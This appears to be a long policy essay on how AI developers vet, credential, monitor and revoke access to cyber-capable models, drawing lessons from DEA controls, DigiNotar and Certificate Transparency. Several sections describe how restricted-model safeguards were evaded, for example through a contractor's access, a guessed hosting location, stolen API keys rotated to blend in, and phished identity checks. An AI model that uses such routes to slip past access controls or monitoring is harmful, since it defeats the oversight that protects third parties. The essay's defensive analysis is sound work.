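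When a pharmacy orders the most tightly controlled medicines from a wholesaler electronically, it signs the order with a digital certificate from the DEA. The wholesaler's software must check that the signature is valid, that the certificate hasn't expired or been revoked, and that the pharmacy's registration covers the class of drug. Manufacturers and distributors report many of these transactions to a DEA database. They must also report suspicious orders, such as unusually large ones, to the agency.

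The opioid crisis showed the limits of this system. Registered companies shipped huge quantities of painkillers through registered pharmacies, and many of the pills reached people with no medical need for them. Much of this was visible in the DEA's records, but the US Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the agency had been slow to respond to the rise in opioid abuse. Three large distributors later agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle claims by states and local governments, without admitting wrongdoing.

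This shows that vetted members can cause great harm while their paperwork is in order, and that a log protects people only if someone reads it and acts. It doesn't prove that registration failed altogether, since nobody can observe how much more diversion there would have been without it. An AI developer has an advantage over the DEA because it can examine a request before answering, while the DEA's database records sales that have already happened.

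### One review for every developer

A testing firm that wants relaxed safeguards from both Anthropic and OpenAI now has to apply to each. Anthropic's approval doesn't even carry over between two accounts owned by the same company. With a shared registry, the firm could submit its evidence once, and a single revocation could take effect at every developer.

*Know Your Researcher Bio* (Chew, 2026) describes a prototype of such a credential for biology, built during a hackathon in April. A human reviewer examines a researcher's identity, institution and intended work, then approves a list of permitted uses. The issuer signs a credential that the researcher can present to an AI biology tool, a DNA supplier or a DNA-making machine in a laboratory. Each of these checks the signature and the issuer's standing, and checks that the credential is still active, rightfully belongs to whoever presents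 it and covers the request. Each can then apply its own rules.

The reviewer's file stays with the issuer. The companies that accept the credential see only a pseudonym, the permitted uses, the expiry date and similar details. They also check a list of revoked credentials, which must be no more than five minutes old, and refuse access if they can't reach it. So in principle, a revocation takes effect everywhere within minutes.

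The prototype passed all 22 verification tests, but the applicants were fictional, and the check that the presenter held the credential used a simulated proof. Chew leaves the rules on who may become a trusted issuer to future work. Setting those rules is the hardest part of the problem, because any company can check a signature once it has decided whose signatures to accept.

A version for security testing could replace the repeated identity checks by stating the firm's name, its accreditation and the kinds of work it may do. Ruiz would still need a grant from the retailer for each job. The two documents should stay separate, because a firm's standing may outlast a five-day permission to attack a server by years.

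If one developer expels a firm for abuse, a shared registry could also stop that firm from moving to another developer. Chew cites research by the think tank RAND that found DNA suppliers have no way to share information about suspicious customers.

### The cost of a single list

To see what a shared registry would give up, suppose that three developers each wrongly reject 5% of honest firms and wrongly admit 2% of the criminals who apply. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that a single registry would have the same error rates.

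| | Three separate reviews | One shared registry |
|---|---|---|
| Honest firm shut out everywhere | 0.05³, or about 0.01% | 5% |
| Criminal admitted by at least one developer | 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9% | 2% |
| Reviews needed for 500 honest firms | 1,500 | 500 |

The registry makes it harder for a criminal to get access to any of the three developers' models, but a criminal who gets into the registry gets access to all of them. It also shuts about 25 of the 500 honest firms out of all three, whereas separate reviews would probably shut no honest firm out of all three. Real reviews aren't independent, because developers look at much the same evidence. A firm without accreditation or recent clients may already fail all of them, so the true difference is smaller than the table shows.

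Mistakes would therefore matter more, and a registry would need an appeal process that a small firm could afford. Competing developers that agreed on whom to refuse might also face antitrust questions.

A single registry would also be an attractive target. A thief could use its list of people who may obtain working exploits to choose which accounts to steal, and the files behind the list would hold passports, client references and test reports. Chew's design keeps those files away from the companies that accept the credential but concentrates them at the issuer. Everyone who relies on a single registry also depends on its funding. In April 2025, the program that runs the CVE catalog nearly lost the US government contract that pays for it.

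Researchers outside the United States would have the most to lose if a shared registry were based there, because an order like the one in June could cut off every foreign member from every participating developer at once. SecureDNA's founders anticipated this kind of problem and took no government money "to preserve international neutrality". Their chain still relies on national authorities, so a researcher's access may depend on whether their country has a willing authority. Baum and colleagues note that commercial services can vet a laboratory anywhere in the world, which would help researchers whose own institutions can't vet them.

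Developers could get much of the benefit of a single list by instead agreeing on a common credential format and accepting several issuers, perhaps an industry body, a national agency and a commercial vetting service. They could share revocations and the reasons for them, and treat each one as grounds for a prompt review rather than an automatic ban, unless the credential was stolen. A firm that one issuer wrongly rejected could apply to another, but so could a criminal. If a developer accepted every issuer's credentials, the criminal would only have to satisfy the most lenient issuer.

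## What happens when a credential is stolen, shared or obtained by deceit?

A criminal who can't satisfy any issuer may still use the access of someone who has. Suppose Ruiz's firm has passed every check for Anthropic's Red Team tier. A thief could copy the key that the firm's software uses to reach Claude. A tester could lend a login to a friend or sell it. A gang could set up its own testing company and apply with false or misleading papers. Or Ruiz could use a valid login to break into another shop's website.

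In all four cases the AI developer sees a request from an approved account, but different defenses help.

| What went wrong | What helps | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stole the credential | Hardware keys, keys that expire quickly, network allowlists | Malicious software on an approved computer |
| The holder lent or sold it | Limits on approved users, network allowlists, monitoring | A holder who types in other people's requests |
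| The applicant used false papers or a front company | Checks against outside registers, client references | A patient gang with a real registered company |
| The rightful holder turned to misuse | Background checks, monitoring, fear of prosecution | Requests that look like ordinary work |

No sign-in rule can stop Ruiz from misusing Ruiz's own access. A signed grant from the system owner would limit the damage in all four cases, as long as the exploit runs only inside a harness that checks the grant. The grant would help much less if the thief wanted code for a widely used program.

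### How criminals use stolen keys

Programs usually identify themselves to an AI service with an API key, a long string of characters that they send with each request. Anyone who has the key can use the account. Much of the public evidence about theft comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

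Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, took access keys for AI services from the systems they broke into. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain and kept attacking a nonprofit. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The activist's software rotated between keys so that the malicious traffic blended in with the owners'. A stolen key gives a criminal free computing and something to sell, and it also hides who is responsible, because the activity appears to come from the legitimate customer.

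These attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos in its cyber cases, so they don't show that anyone has used a stolen key to get Red Team help from Mythos. But some criminals are trying to reach restricted models. One Russian-speaking actor stole several providers' keys from an AI vendor, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The actor said it wanted access to a pre-release Claude model, but every attempt to reach one failed. Anthropic also reports that groups have tried to gain access through vendors, evaluators and trusted access programs.

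### The Mythos Preview case

In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum apparently gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later, on April 21, relying on one unnamed person and documents Bloomberg had seen. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

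Most of the details come from a single Bloomberg report. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group used this person's access and guessed where Anthropic hosted the model, based on leaked information about the company's past practices. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that, according to Bloomberg, the group used the model for harmless tasks, not attacks.

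Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that this affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. VKTR noted soon afterwards that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off the access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities.

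If Bloomberg's source was right, the group had access for at least two weeks and still had it when the story appeared. It is unclear when that access ended. Anthropic's later finding of no malicious activity on Mythos is consistent with the claim that the group did nothing harmful, but the finding is general and doesn't describe this incident.

According to reports, nobody stole the contractor's login, because the contractor belonged to the group. A hardware key would not have helped, since the contractor could have plugged it in. Checking whether the account was entitled to use that model might have helped, even after the group guessed the location.

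David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. If, for example, 3,000 people had access and each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. For a team of 75, the most that Anthropic's Red Team tier allows, it would be about 7%. But across 100 teams of that size, or 7,500 people, a leak would be almost certain. The cap makes it easier to find out who leaked, but it can't rule out leaks in a large program.

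### Forged requests from real police accounts

Technology companies have long faced a similar problem with police requests for user data. They usually require a subpoena or search warrant. In an emergency, such as a kidnapping, US police can send an emergency data request for immediate access without a warrant. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) warned that criminals were increasingly forging these requests and sending them from hacked police and government email accounts.

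The message came from a genuine email address, so it passed the most obvious check on who had sent it even though the authorization was false. No officer had asked for the data, and there was no emergency. Companies also had little time to investigate, because someone could die if they delayed a real request.

KrebsOnSecurity (2024) found a market in which some sellers offered to send the fake requests themselves, while others sold access to a hijacked account and left the buyer to forge any documents. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (November 2024) alerted companies to the trend, which involved both American and foreign government email addresses.

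Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in July 2021 to require courts to sign certain orders digitally, according to Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* (2022). Digital signatures would help a company spot a forged court order, but they would help less with emergency requests, which come without one.

Some companies moved the requests out of email. Kodex, a startup co-founded by former FBI agent Matt Donahue, builds portals where police submit requests. The portals admit only listed accounts and check for unusual behavior. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) also described Kodex's plan to give police agencies worldwide something like a credit rating. But TechSpot reported that a review by Kodex, which sells request portals, found that over 80% of listed companies still accepted requests by email.

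Criminals also adapted to the portals. Some sellers advertised hacked or fraudulently created Kodex accounts. A member of one hacking group said it had used compromised police accounts on Kodex until the company locked the group out. The group also claimed to be negotiating with a US deputy whose personal details someone had published, offering to take the details down if the deputy rented out their access. These are criminals' boasts, but it is plausible that criminals would pressure account holders once a stolen email password is no longer enough.

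A portal also doesn't show whether there is an emergency. To find out, a company has to ask the police agency, using contact details it found independently. An AI developer could check a grant in the retailer's name the same way, by contacting the retailer, though calling every client about every test would be slow.

### False papers and real professionals

Requiring photo ID and a live selfie is a good defense against a crude impostor, but it can fail when the real person is tricked into completing the check. Anthropic describes an actor who sent victims to imitation verification pages that relayed everything to a real identity check. The victims used their own faces and documents, which matched, and the actor captured the verified session.

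A front company can have genuine papers too. Anthropic says the Chinese developer MiniMax ran a service that resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious link to its owner. A criminal group that wanted Red Team Access could register a similar company and wait a year. Anthropic's other requirements for small testing firms, such as two certified testers and a recent client reference, would make this slower and more expensive, but they would not stop a group that could afford to hire real testers and do some honest work first.

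Professional skill is also poor evidence of honesty. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. Anthropic identified two of the operators in a separate espionage campaign as computing students. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. People like these might pass a background check because they may have no record to find.

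### What members must do to protect their accounts

Existing individual members of Daybreak had until October 1, 2026, to adopt the physical security key that OpenAI requires. Users can be tricked into typing passwords and texted codes into a fake website that forwards them to the real one. A physical key protects against this attack by signing a random challenge together with the address of the site the user is visiting. If the site is fake, the signature contains the wrong address and the real site rejects it.

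OpenAI also turns off passwords, texted and emailed codes, and standard email recovery for these accounts, since a thief could use any of them to get around the hardware key. As a result, OpenAI says, a member who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may never get the account back.

Anthropic requires phishing-resistant sign-in for its Red Team and Specialized tiers and will extend this requirement to Defense Access on December 15, 2026. Until then, Defense Access members need only some form of multi-factor sign-in.

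Even a hardware key protects only the sign-in. Afterwards the service gives the browser a session token, a temporary pass that spares the user from signing in again for each request, and malware can copy it. Anthropic found criminals who offered discounted AI access through an app that stole its users' keys and session tokens. When a victim reset an account, the software stole the next session too. It therefore matters that Red Team users work on devices their organization controls and that the Specialized tier adds protection against malware.

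API keys need a different remedy, because a program can't touch a hardware key every time it sends a request. Defense members must currently replace their API keys at least every seven days. If a key is stolen at a random moment, it stays usable for an average of 3.5 days if it has a seven-day life, or 30 minutes if it has a one-hour life.

That difference is large compared with the time an attack can take. In one intrusion that Anthropic investigated, a criminal went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A seven-day key stolen at a random time has at least three hours left 98% of the time (165 of its 168 hours), while a one-hour key never has that long left.

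From December 15, Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived API keys for Defense Access. Its setup instructions already require the two higher tiers to turn API keys off, although the application checklist for those tiers still mentions replacing them every seven days. The company recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity to a system the customer already runs and receives a short-lived credential. Programmers then have no permanent key to accidentally leave in public code. But a thief who remains inside the customer's systems may be able to keep requesting new credentials.

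For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also keeps an allowlist of internet addresses from which an approved organization may send API requests. This stops a thief who copies a key and uses it at home, but not one who routes requests through the organization's own network. The outbound network controls that Anthropic requires instead restrict what the organization's computers may connect to, which makes it harder for malicious software to send a stolen key out.

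Lending is harder to prevent by technical means. Both companies forbid members to share their access with outsiders. If a firm in Anthropic's Red Team or Specialized tier exceeds its limit of approved users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. The software counts accounts, so it can't detect when someone other than the approved user is using one.

### Detecting misuse after access

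A front company or a corrupt tester can meet all of these requirements, so a developer also has to look at what members do. One request seldom reveals much, but several days of activity might show a sudden change of targets or an account in use from two countries at once.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Software that examines each request and then discards it can't connect the attempts. Anthropic has therefore kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days since June 9, 2026. This applies even to most business customers with whom it had previously agreed to keep nothing.

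By default, no employee can read this material. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each viewing goes into a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Members of the Cyber Verification Program must also accept retention of their conversations with Claude. Anthropic's guide lets an organization with an exemption avoid this for internal work, but not for client work. A testing firm has good reason to dislike this, because its conversations may describe unrepaired flaws in a client's systems, and thieves could steal the retained copy. Banks, hospitals and law firms also have legal duties of confidentiality.

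Zero data retention also appeals to people who evade the rules. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide what the researchers were asking. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that retained no data.

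Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that the two companies are competing to detect patterns without reading customers' conversations. Their designs differ in who receives the warning.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems look for patterns across the conversations, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI can act on the alert, and the customer can appeal by choosing to share more. Projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention must have this system set up.

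Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposes keeping the logs in the customer's own cloud storage and sending alerts to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's employees. The customer must then find staff to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

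Anthropic's design is well suited to catching theft because it sends alerts to the customer. An honest bank wants to catch a thief who is using its key, and it can ask the employee whose account sent the requests. The design is much weaker against a front company, because the alerts go to the people who are misusing the model. The announcement doesn't explain what Anthropic would do if a customer ignored its alerts.

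With OpenAI's design, a dishonest customer can't keep the alert from OpenAI. But an alert for severe exploit development would describe both Ruiz's ordinary work and a criminal's. To clear itself, Ruiz's firm might have to show OpenAI conversations it had promised its client it would keep private. If the firm could instead show a signed grant that covered the target and the date, it might not need to reveal much else.

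### Removing a member

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for violating the cyber-related parts of its usage policy between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and investigations. The total covers its services in general and doesn't show how many of the accounts, if any, belonged to vetted users. Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides to their programs list what members may not do, but neither gives the number of members removed.

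The reported access to Mythos Preview is therefore the clearest public case of a failure inside such a program, and nobody has reported an attack even in that case. This public record is weak evidence that members behave well, because a company can count only the misuse it detects, and misuse by a corrupt tester whose requests resemble normal work is the hardest to detect.

Removing access also prevents only future misuse. Anthropic can disable an account within moments of discovering a theft, but it can't take back an exploit that the thief has already copied. To warn the owners of vulnerable systems, it would need to know what the model had written, and under zero retention the customer may have the only record.

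## Who checks the verifier?

Attackers can use stolen logins and front companies to deceive a verifier that is trying to do its job, but the verifier itself can also fail. An intruder may break into its systems and approve a false application, or a hurried reviewer may approve one by mistake. Someone may bribe or threaten a reviewer, and a government may order the verifier to approve a firm it would otherwise have refused. A company that reviews its own customers may also review the highest-paying ones less strictly.

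A wrong approval looks the same as a correct one, whatever the cause. If an intruder uses an issuer's key to sign a grant that lets Ruiz's firm attack a shop that never agreed to a test, the signature is still valid, so the harness allows the attack.

An auditor could check the verifier, but auditors can also make mistakes and take bribes, so someone has to check the auditor, and someone else has to check that person. This regress has no natural end. If it stopped at a final checker, everyone would have to trust that person with no way to catch their mistakes or bribe-taking.

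The authorities that sign websites' certificates have the same problem. Browser makers and site owners have not found an authority that can't fail, so they made false certificates easier to discover and penalized the authorities that issued them. Few of these safeguards existed in 2011, when an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar vouched for websites around the world and issued certificates for Dutch government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's investigation for the Dutch interior ministry, dates the first intrusion to June 17, 2011. By July 1 the intruder had reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers, and on July 10 issued the first false certificates. One covered Google's subdomains, including Gmail's.

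With that certificate, an attacker who could divert a user's traffic could pose as Google and capture the user's mail and password. Many browsers check with the issuing authority that a certificate is still valid, so DigiNotar's records roughly show who encountered the false one. The checks on it came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The number of people is uncertain because several can share an address and some older browsers did not check.

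DigiNotar's staff found false certificates on July 19, after they repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with the company's records. They revoked the ones they found but missed the Google certificate, which was still valid. They also hired a security firm, and by the end of the month they believed they had contained the intrusion. eSecurity Planet's *Fraudulent SSL Cert for Google Revoked* quotes the parent company, Vasco, as saying that an outside audit had concluded at the time that DigiNotar had revoked every false certificate.

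An ordinary customer of an Iranian internet provider exposed it on August 28, seven weeks after the first false certificates were issued, by writing on a Google help forum that the Chrome browser had blocked Google's site. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own addresses, so it rejected a false one that passed the standard test.

Investigators identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out more. DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering.

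### How browsers removed DigiNotar

Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains why Mozilla permanently dropped DigiNotar from its Firefox browser. DigiNotar had known about false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own website. Nobody knew how many existed, and attackers were already using them. Mozilla had kept Comodo, another certificate authority broken into that year, because Comodo contained the problem and reported it immediately. Treating the two differently gives other authorities a reason to report their failures.

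Size may also protect an authority. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, put Comodo's market share at roughly a quarter and suggested that an authority that size might be too large to fail.

Deleting DigiNotar from Firefox's list of authorities was not enough, because its certificates could become valid again if another authority had also signed for it. Mozilla (2011) therefore made Firefox explicitly distrust DigiNotar.

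Removal also hurt honest site owners, who had to replace their certificates. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that the Dutch government could no longer guarantee the security of its own websites and took over DigiNotar's operations. A court declared the company bankrupt on September 20.

A reader of Mozilla's announcement complained that Mozilla had acted as judge, jury and executioner. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Firefox, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. Competition is only a partial check on a browser maker, but it means that no single company decides for all users.

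DigiNotar had passed outside scrutiny. According to ENISA, an independent auditor examined it every year against a European standard. Fox-IT still found weak administrator passwords and no antivirus protection. The damage reached companies that had never chosen DigiNotar, because browsers trusted about 600 authorities and any of them could issue a certificate for any site. If each authority independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year would be about 45%.

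AI developers would recreate this weakness if they accepted a grant for the retailer's servers from any recognized issuer. The retailer could avoid this by stating in advance which issuer may sign for its systems. ENISA recommended a similar measure, called pinning, for websites.

### How public certificate logs work

Certificate Transparency, a system that engineers at Google started, makes false certificates visible to the people they harm. It works as follows:

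1. A site's owner asks an authority for a certificate. The authority checks that the owner controls the site and prepares a draft that browsers will reject.
2. The authority sends the draft to public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches the timestamps to the finished certificate and gives it to the owner.
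4. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the timestamps. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
5. Programs called monitors read the logs and alert site owners who have signed up when a certificate for their site appears.

Operators can add entries to a log but can't secretly change or delete old ones, because of the way the log combines hashes. Suppose it contains four certificates, A, B, C and D. The log calculates a hash of each one, then hashes the results in pairs:

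AB = H(H(A), H(B))

CD = H(H(C), H(D))

root = H(AB, CD)

The log's operator signs the root. To prove that the log contains C, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash AB. Anyone who has C can calculate its hash, combine it with D's to get CD, combine that with AB, and compare the result with the signed root. A proof needs two hashes for a log of four certificates and about 30 for a log of a billion, because each extra hash doubles the number of certificates a proof can cover.

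A second kind of proof shows that the log has kept its old entries. If the operator adds E and F, the new root is the hash of the old root and EF. The operator supplies EF, and a monitor that saved the old root checks that hashing it with EF produces the new root. If the operator had replaced A, the check would fail.

With this system in place, Chrome and Safari would have rejected the Google certificate that DigiNotar's intruder issued unless it was logged, and logging it would have alerted Google, probably within a day or so. MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, a page on Mozilla's developer site, adds that the logs help browser makers decide whether to distrust an authority.

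### What the logs miss

A log doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and an attacker may be able to use the certificate before the log publishes it. The logs protect only people whose browsers require the timestamps. A dishonest operator could try to show different versions of a log to different people, which is one reason to have several logs. Certificate Transparency calls for logs run by different organizations in different jurisdictions.

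Above all, someone has to monitor what the verifier approves. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for one of the company's internet addresses without permission. The first dated from February 2024, but Cloudflare learned of the problem from outsiders around the start of September 2025. It found no evidence that anyone had abused the certificates.

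Cloudflare runs certificate logs and offers alerts to its own customers, so few companies were better placed to notice the rogue certificates issued for its DNS service. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* quotes the company as admitting, "We failed three times." Its system didn't send alerts for certificates that named a numerical address, and its filters couldn't have picked out the important alerts anyway. Customers can also miss false certificates, because Cloudflare leaves the alerts off by default and they don't cover look-alike names such as cloudf1are.com.

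When the logs show that an authority has been careless, browser makers can respond less abruptly than they did in 2011. According to Cloudflare, Chrome and Mozilla decided to stop trusting certificates that Entrust issued after November 2024 because they were concerned about whether Entrust was complying with security standards. A cutoff date lets sites keep using the certificates they already have, which makes it easier to remove a large authority. A cutoff date wouldn't have been safe with DigiNotar, because an unknown number of its existing certificates were false.

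### Break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

An AI developer that runs a trusted access program is also a verifier, and an intruder who controlled a reviewer's account might be able to approve a false applicant. Outsiders got into internal systems at both companies in 2026, though neither intrusion is known to have led to a false approval.

On July 25, researchers at the security company Hacktron took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) reports that these accounts gave them access to the company's internal code, which they proved by submitting a harmless proposed change. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their first report and later paid them $6,500. OpenAI noted that the payment was only for the flaw on its side, and that its bug bounty had explicitly excluded the community forum they had attacked along the way.

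In October, the startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The data they reached included meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of Washington Post reporting.

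Anthropic confirmed limited access, which included some business contacts and basic account records but no customer conversations, model weights or code for its AI systems. It said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to other companies' products, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the bug bounty's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report at the Post's request. He judged the problem serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

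Both companies disputed whether the researchers had stayed within what the bounty permitted. Even a company that both owns the system and develops the AI may disagree with a tester about what it authorized.

### A log of permissions

An issuer could send every grant to public logs before it takes effect, and the harness could refuse any grant without timestamps from two of those logs. But if the logs were readable, criminals could learn from them when the retailer's guards might mistake a real attack for a penetration test, and which testing firms might hold reports of the retailer's unrepaired flaws.

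The log could instead publish only a hash of each grant. If it hashed only the retailer's domain name, a criminal could uncover the name by hashing a list of well-known names and looking for matches. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, but it also stops the retailer from searching for its own name, so someone who can read the full grant has to send the alert.

The log's operator could do this. The retailer would register its domain by proving control of it, as AWS's customers do, and name two contacts, such as its head of security and its lawyer. When a grant naming the domain arrived, the operator would alert both, and the retailer could object before the test began. This would help against an issuer that an intruder had breached or a criminal had bribed, and would also catch an employee who had signed without authority. The operator would be one more party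 to trust. Auditors could use the published hashes to check that it hadn't altered or deleted any grants, but they would have to plant grants of their own to check that it sent the alerts.

The alert also has to reach the right party. Public records for an IP address may name only the cloud company that owns it, not the retailer that rents the machine. In the Iowa case, an alert could have started the argument before the testers reached the courthouse, but only if the operator had known the county had an interest in the building.

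Too many alerts would train people to ignore them. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* describes a filter that suppresses alerts for certificates the company obtained on a customer's behalf. A permission log could similarly skip alerts for grants signed with the retailer's registered key. But a thief who stole that key could then sign grants without setting off an alert, so sending a daily list of those grants would be safer than sending nothing.

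A log of grants shows what issuers allowed, but not what testers did. In dos Santos's penetration testing software, a separate log records each action, and each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ ∥ hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the record of action i, and ∥ joins the two pieces of text. If someone edits the fifth record, its hash changes and so does every later one. In dos Santos's tests, the software detected altered and missing records. But someone with full control of the log could rewrite all of it and recalculate every hash. Preventing this requires regularly storing the latest hash somewhere the tester can't change it, such as a public log. Dos Santos has designed this step but not built it.

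### When two signers are really one

A program could also require two reviewers to approve each application. Suppose each wrongly approves 1% of bad applications. If their errors are independent, both approve 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of bad applications. If they tend to make the same mistakes, that rate is higher, because the second reviewer wrongly approves more than 1% of the bad applications that fooled the first.

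| Second reviewer's error rate when the first has erred | Bad applications approved, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 100% (identical errors) | 100 |

Two employees who read the same forged certificate are probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

DigiNotar shows how easy it is to overestimate independence. The Dutch government's response team told Mozilla that DigiNotar issued the government's certificates separately from the rest and that the intruder hadn't compromised them. Mozilla exempted those certificates from the removal at the government's request, but ended the exemption within days, after the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assurance. Fox-IT found that the intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers. A single username and password could open them all, according to Fox-IT's interim report,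 quoted in IEEE Spectrum.

Signers are more independent if they work for different organizations and examine different evidence. An accreditation body could vouch for Ruiz's firm while the retailer signs the grant. A forged certificate that fooled the accreditation body would not convince the retailer that it had ordered a test. A criminal would also have to bribe people at both organizations.

Signers in different countries offer some protection against government pressure. In 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a state certificate that would have let the government read their encrypted traffic, but browser makers based abroad blocked it.

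But honest firms also have to satisfy both signers. If each signer wrongly refuses 5% of them, again independently, the two together refuse 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. It would make sense to reserve the rule for the most dangerous access. Anthropic's joint review with the US government for its Specialized tier may not amount to two signatures, since the officials may only advise.

### Audits and planted applications

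Before the public logs existed, auditors of signing authorities tended to look at working practices and past performance rather than technical correctness, according to Certificate Transparency. An auditor of a trusted access program could learn more by rechecking a random sample of approvals. If 2% of approvals were wrong and the auditor recognized every error, a sample of 100 would reveal at least one error about 87% of the time. If only 0.1% were wrong, it would do so about 10% of the time. Sampling can therefore expose careless reviewing, but it will probably miss a single approved front company.

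An auditor who reads the same convincing documents as the reviewer may make the same mistake. Planted applications avoid this problem because the tester already knows the right answer. In 2007, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office used a fake company to obtain a license for radioactive materials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 28 days. They then altered the license to remove the limit on how much they could buy.

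Outsiders could test Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviews in the same way, with the companies' consent and an arrangement to cancel access as soon as a false applicant got it. This would give a rough error rate. If reviewers approved 3 of 60 planted applications, the measured rate would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. The measured rate would also apply only to frauds about as clever as the testers' own.

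### Sellers, reviewers and appeals

On the web, different organizations share the work of verifying a site's identity. Site owners pay a certificate authority, browser makers decide whether to trust it, and monitors watch the certificates it issues. A browser maker can remove a bad authority without losing a customer. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI each sell the model, judge the applicants, control the safeguards and watch for misuse.

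OpenAI tells customers that a contract or purchase alone doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak. That rule is sensible, but neither company's guide explains whether application reviewers work separately from sales staff. A developer could show that separation by barring sales staff from the decisions and letting an outside auditor examine any exceptions made for large customers.

Alerts and planted applications mostly catch wrong approvals, while appeals catch wrong refusals, which an honest firm has good reason to report. Reapplying to Anthropic helps a firm that forgot a document, but not one that thinks the reviewer misjudged a complete application, because Anthropic decides again and its guide doesn't promise to give reasons for a refusal. A panel that had no part in the first decision could hear such cases. If it overturned a large share of the refusals it heard, the developer would know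 that its first review needed work.

The two guides don't report an outside audit of the reviews, an error rate or the number of applicants refused, and they don't cite any law that requires these. Guides for applicants don't usually include such information, so its absence doesn't show that nobody has audited the programs. But a retailer whose systems depend on these decisions can't learn from the guides how often the decisions are wrong.

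The European Union's rules for signing authorities show what a law could demand. In 2011, ENISA noted that European law required only telecommunications companies to report breaches. Signing authorities must now report significant breaches within 24 hours, and those with the highest legal status need an outside audit at least every two years.

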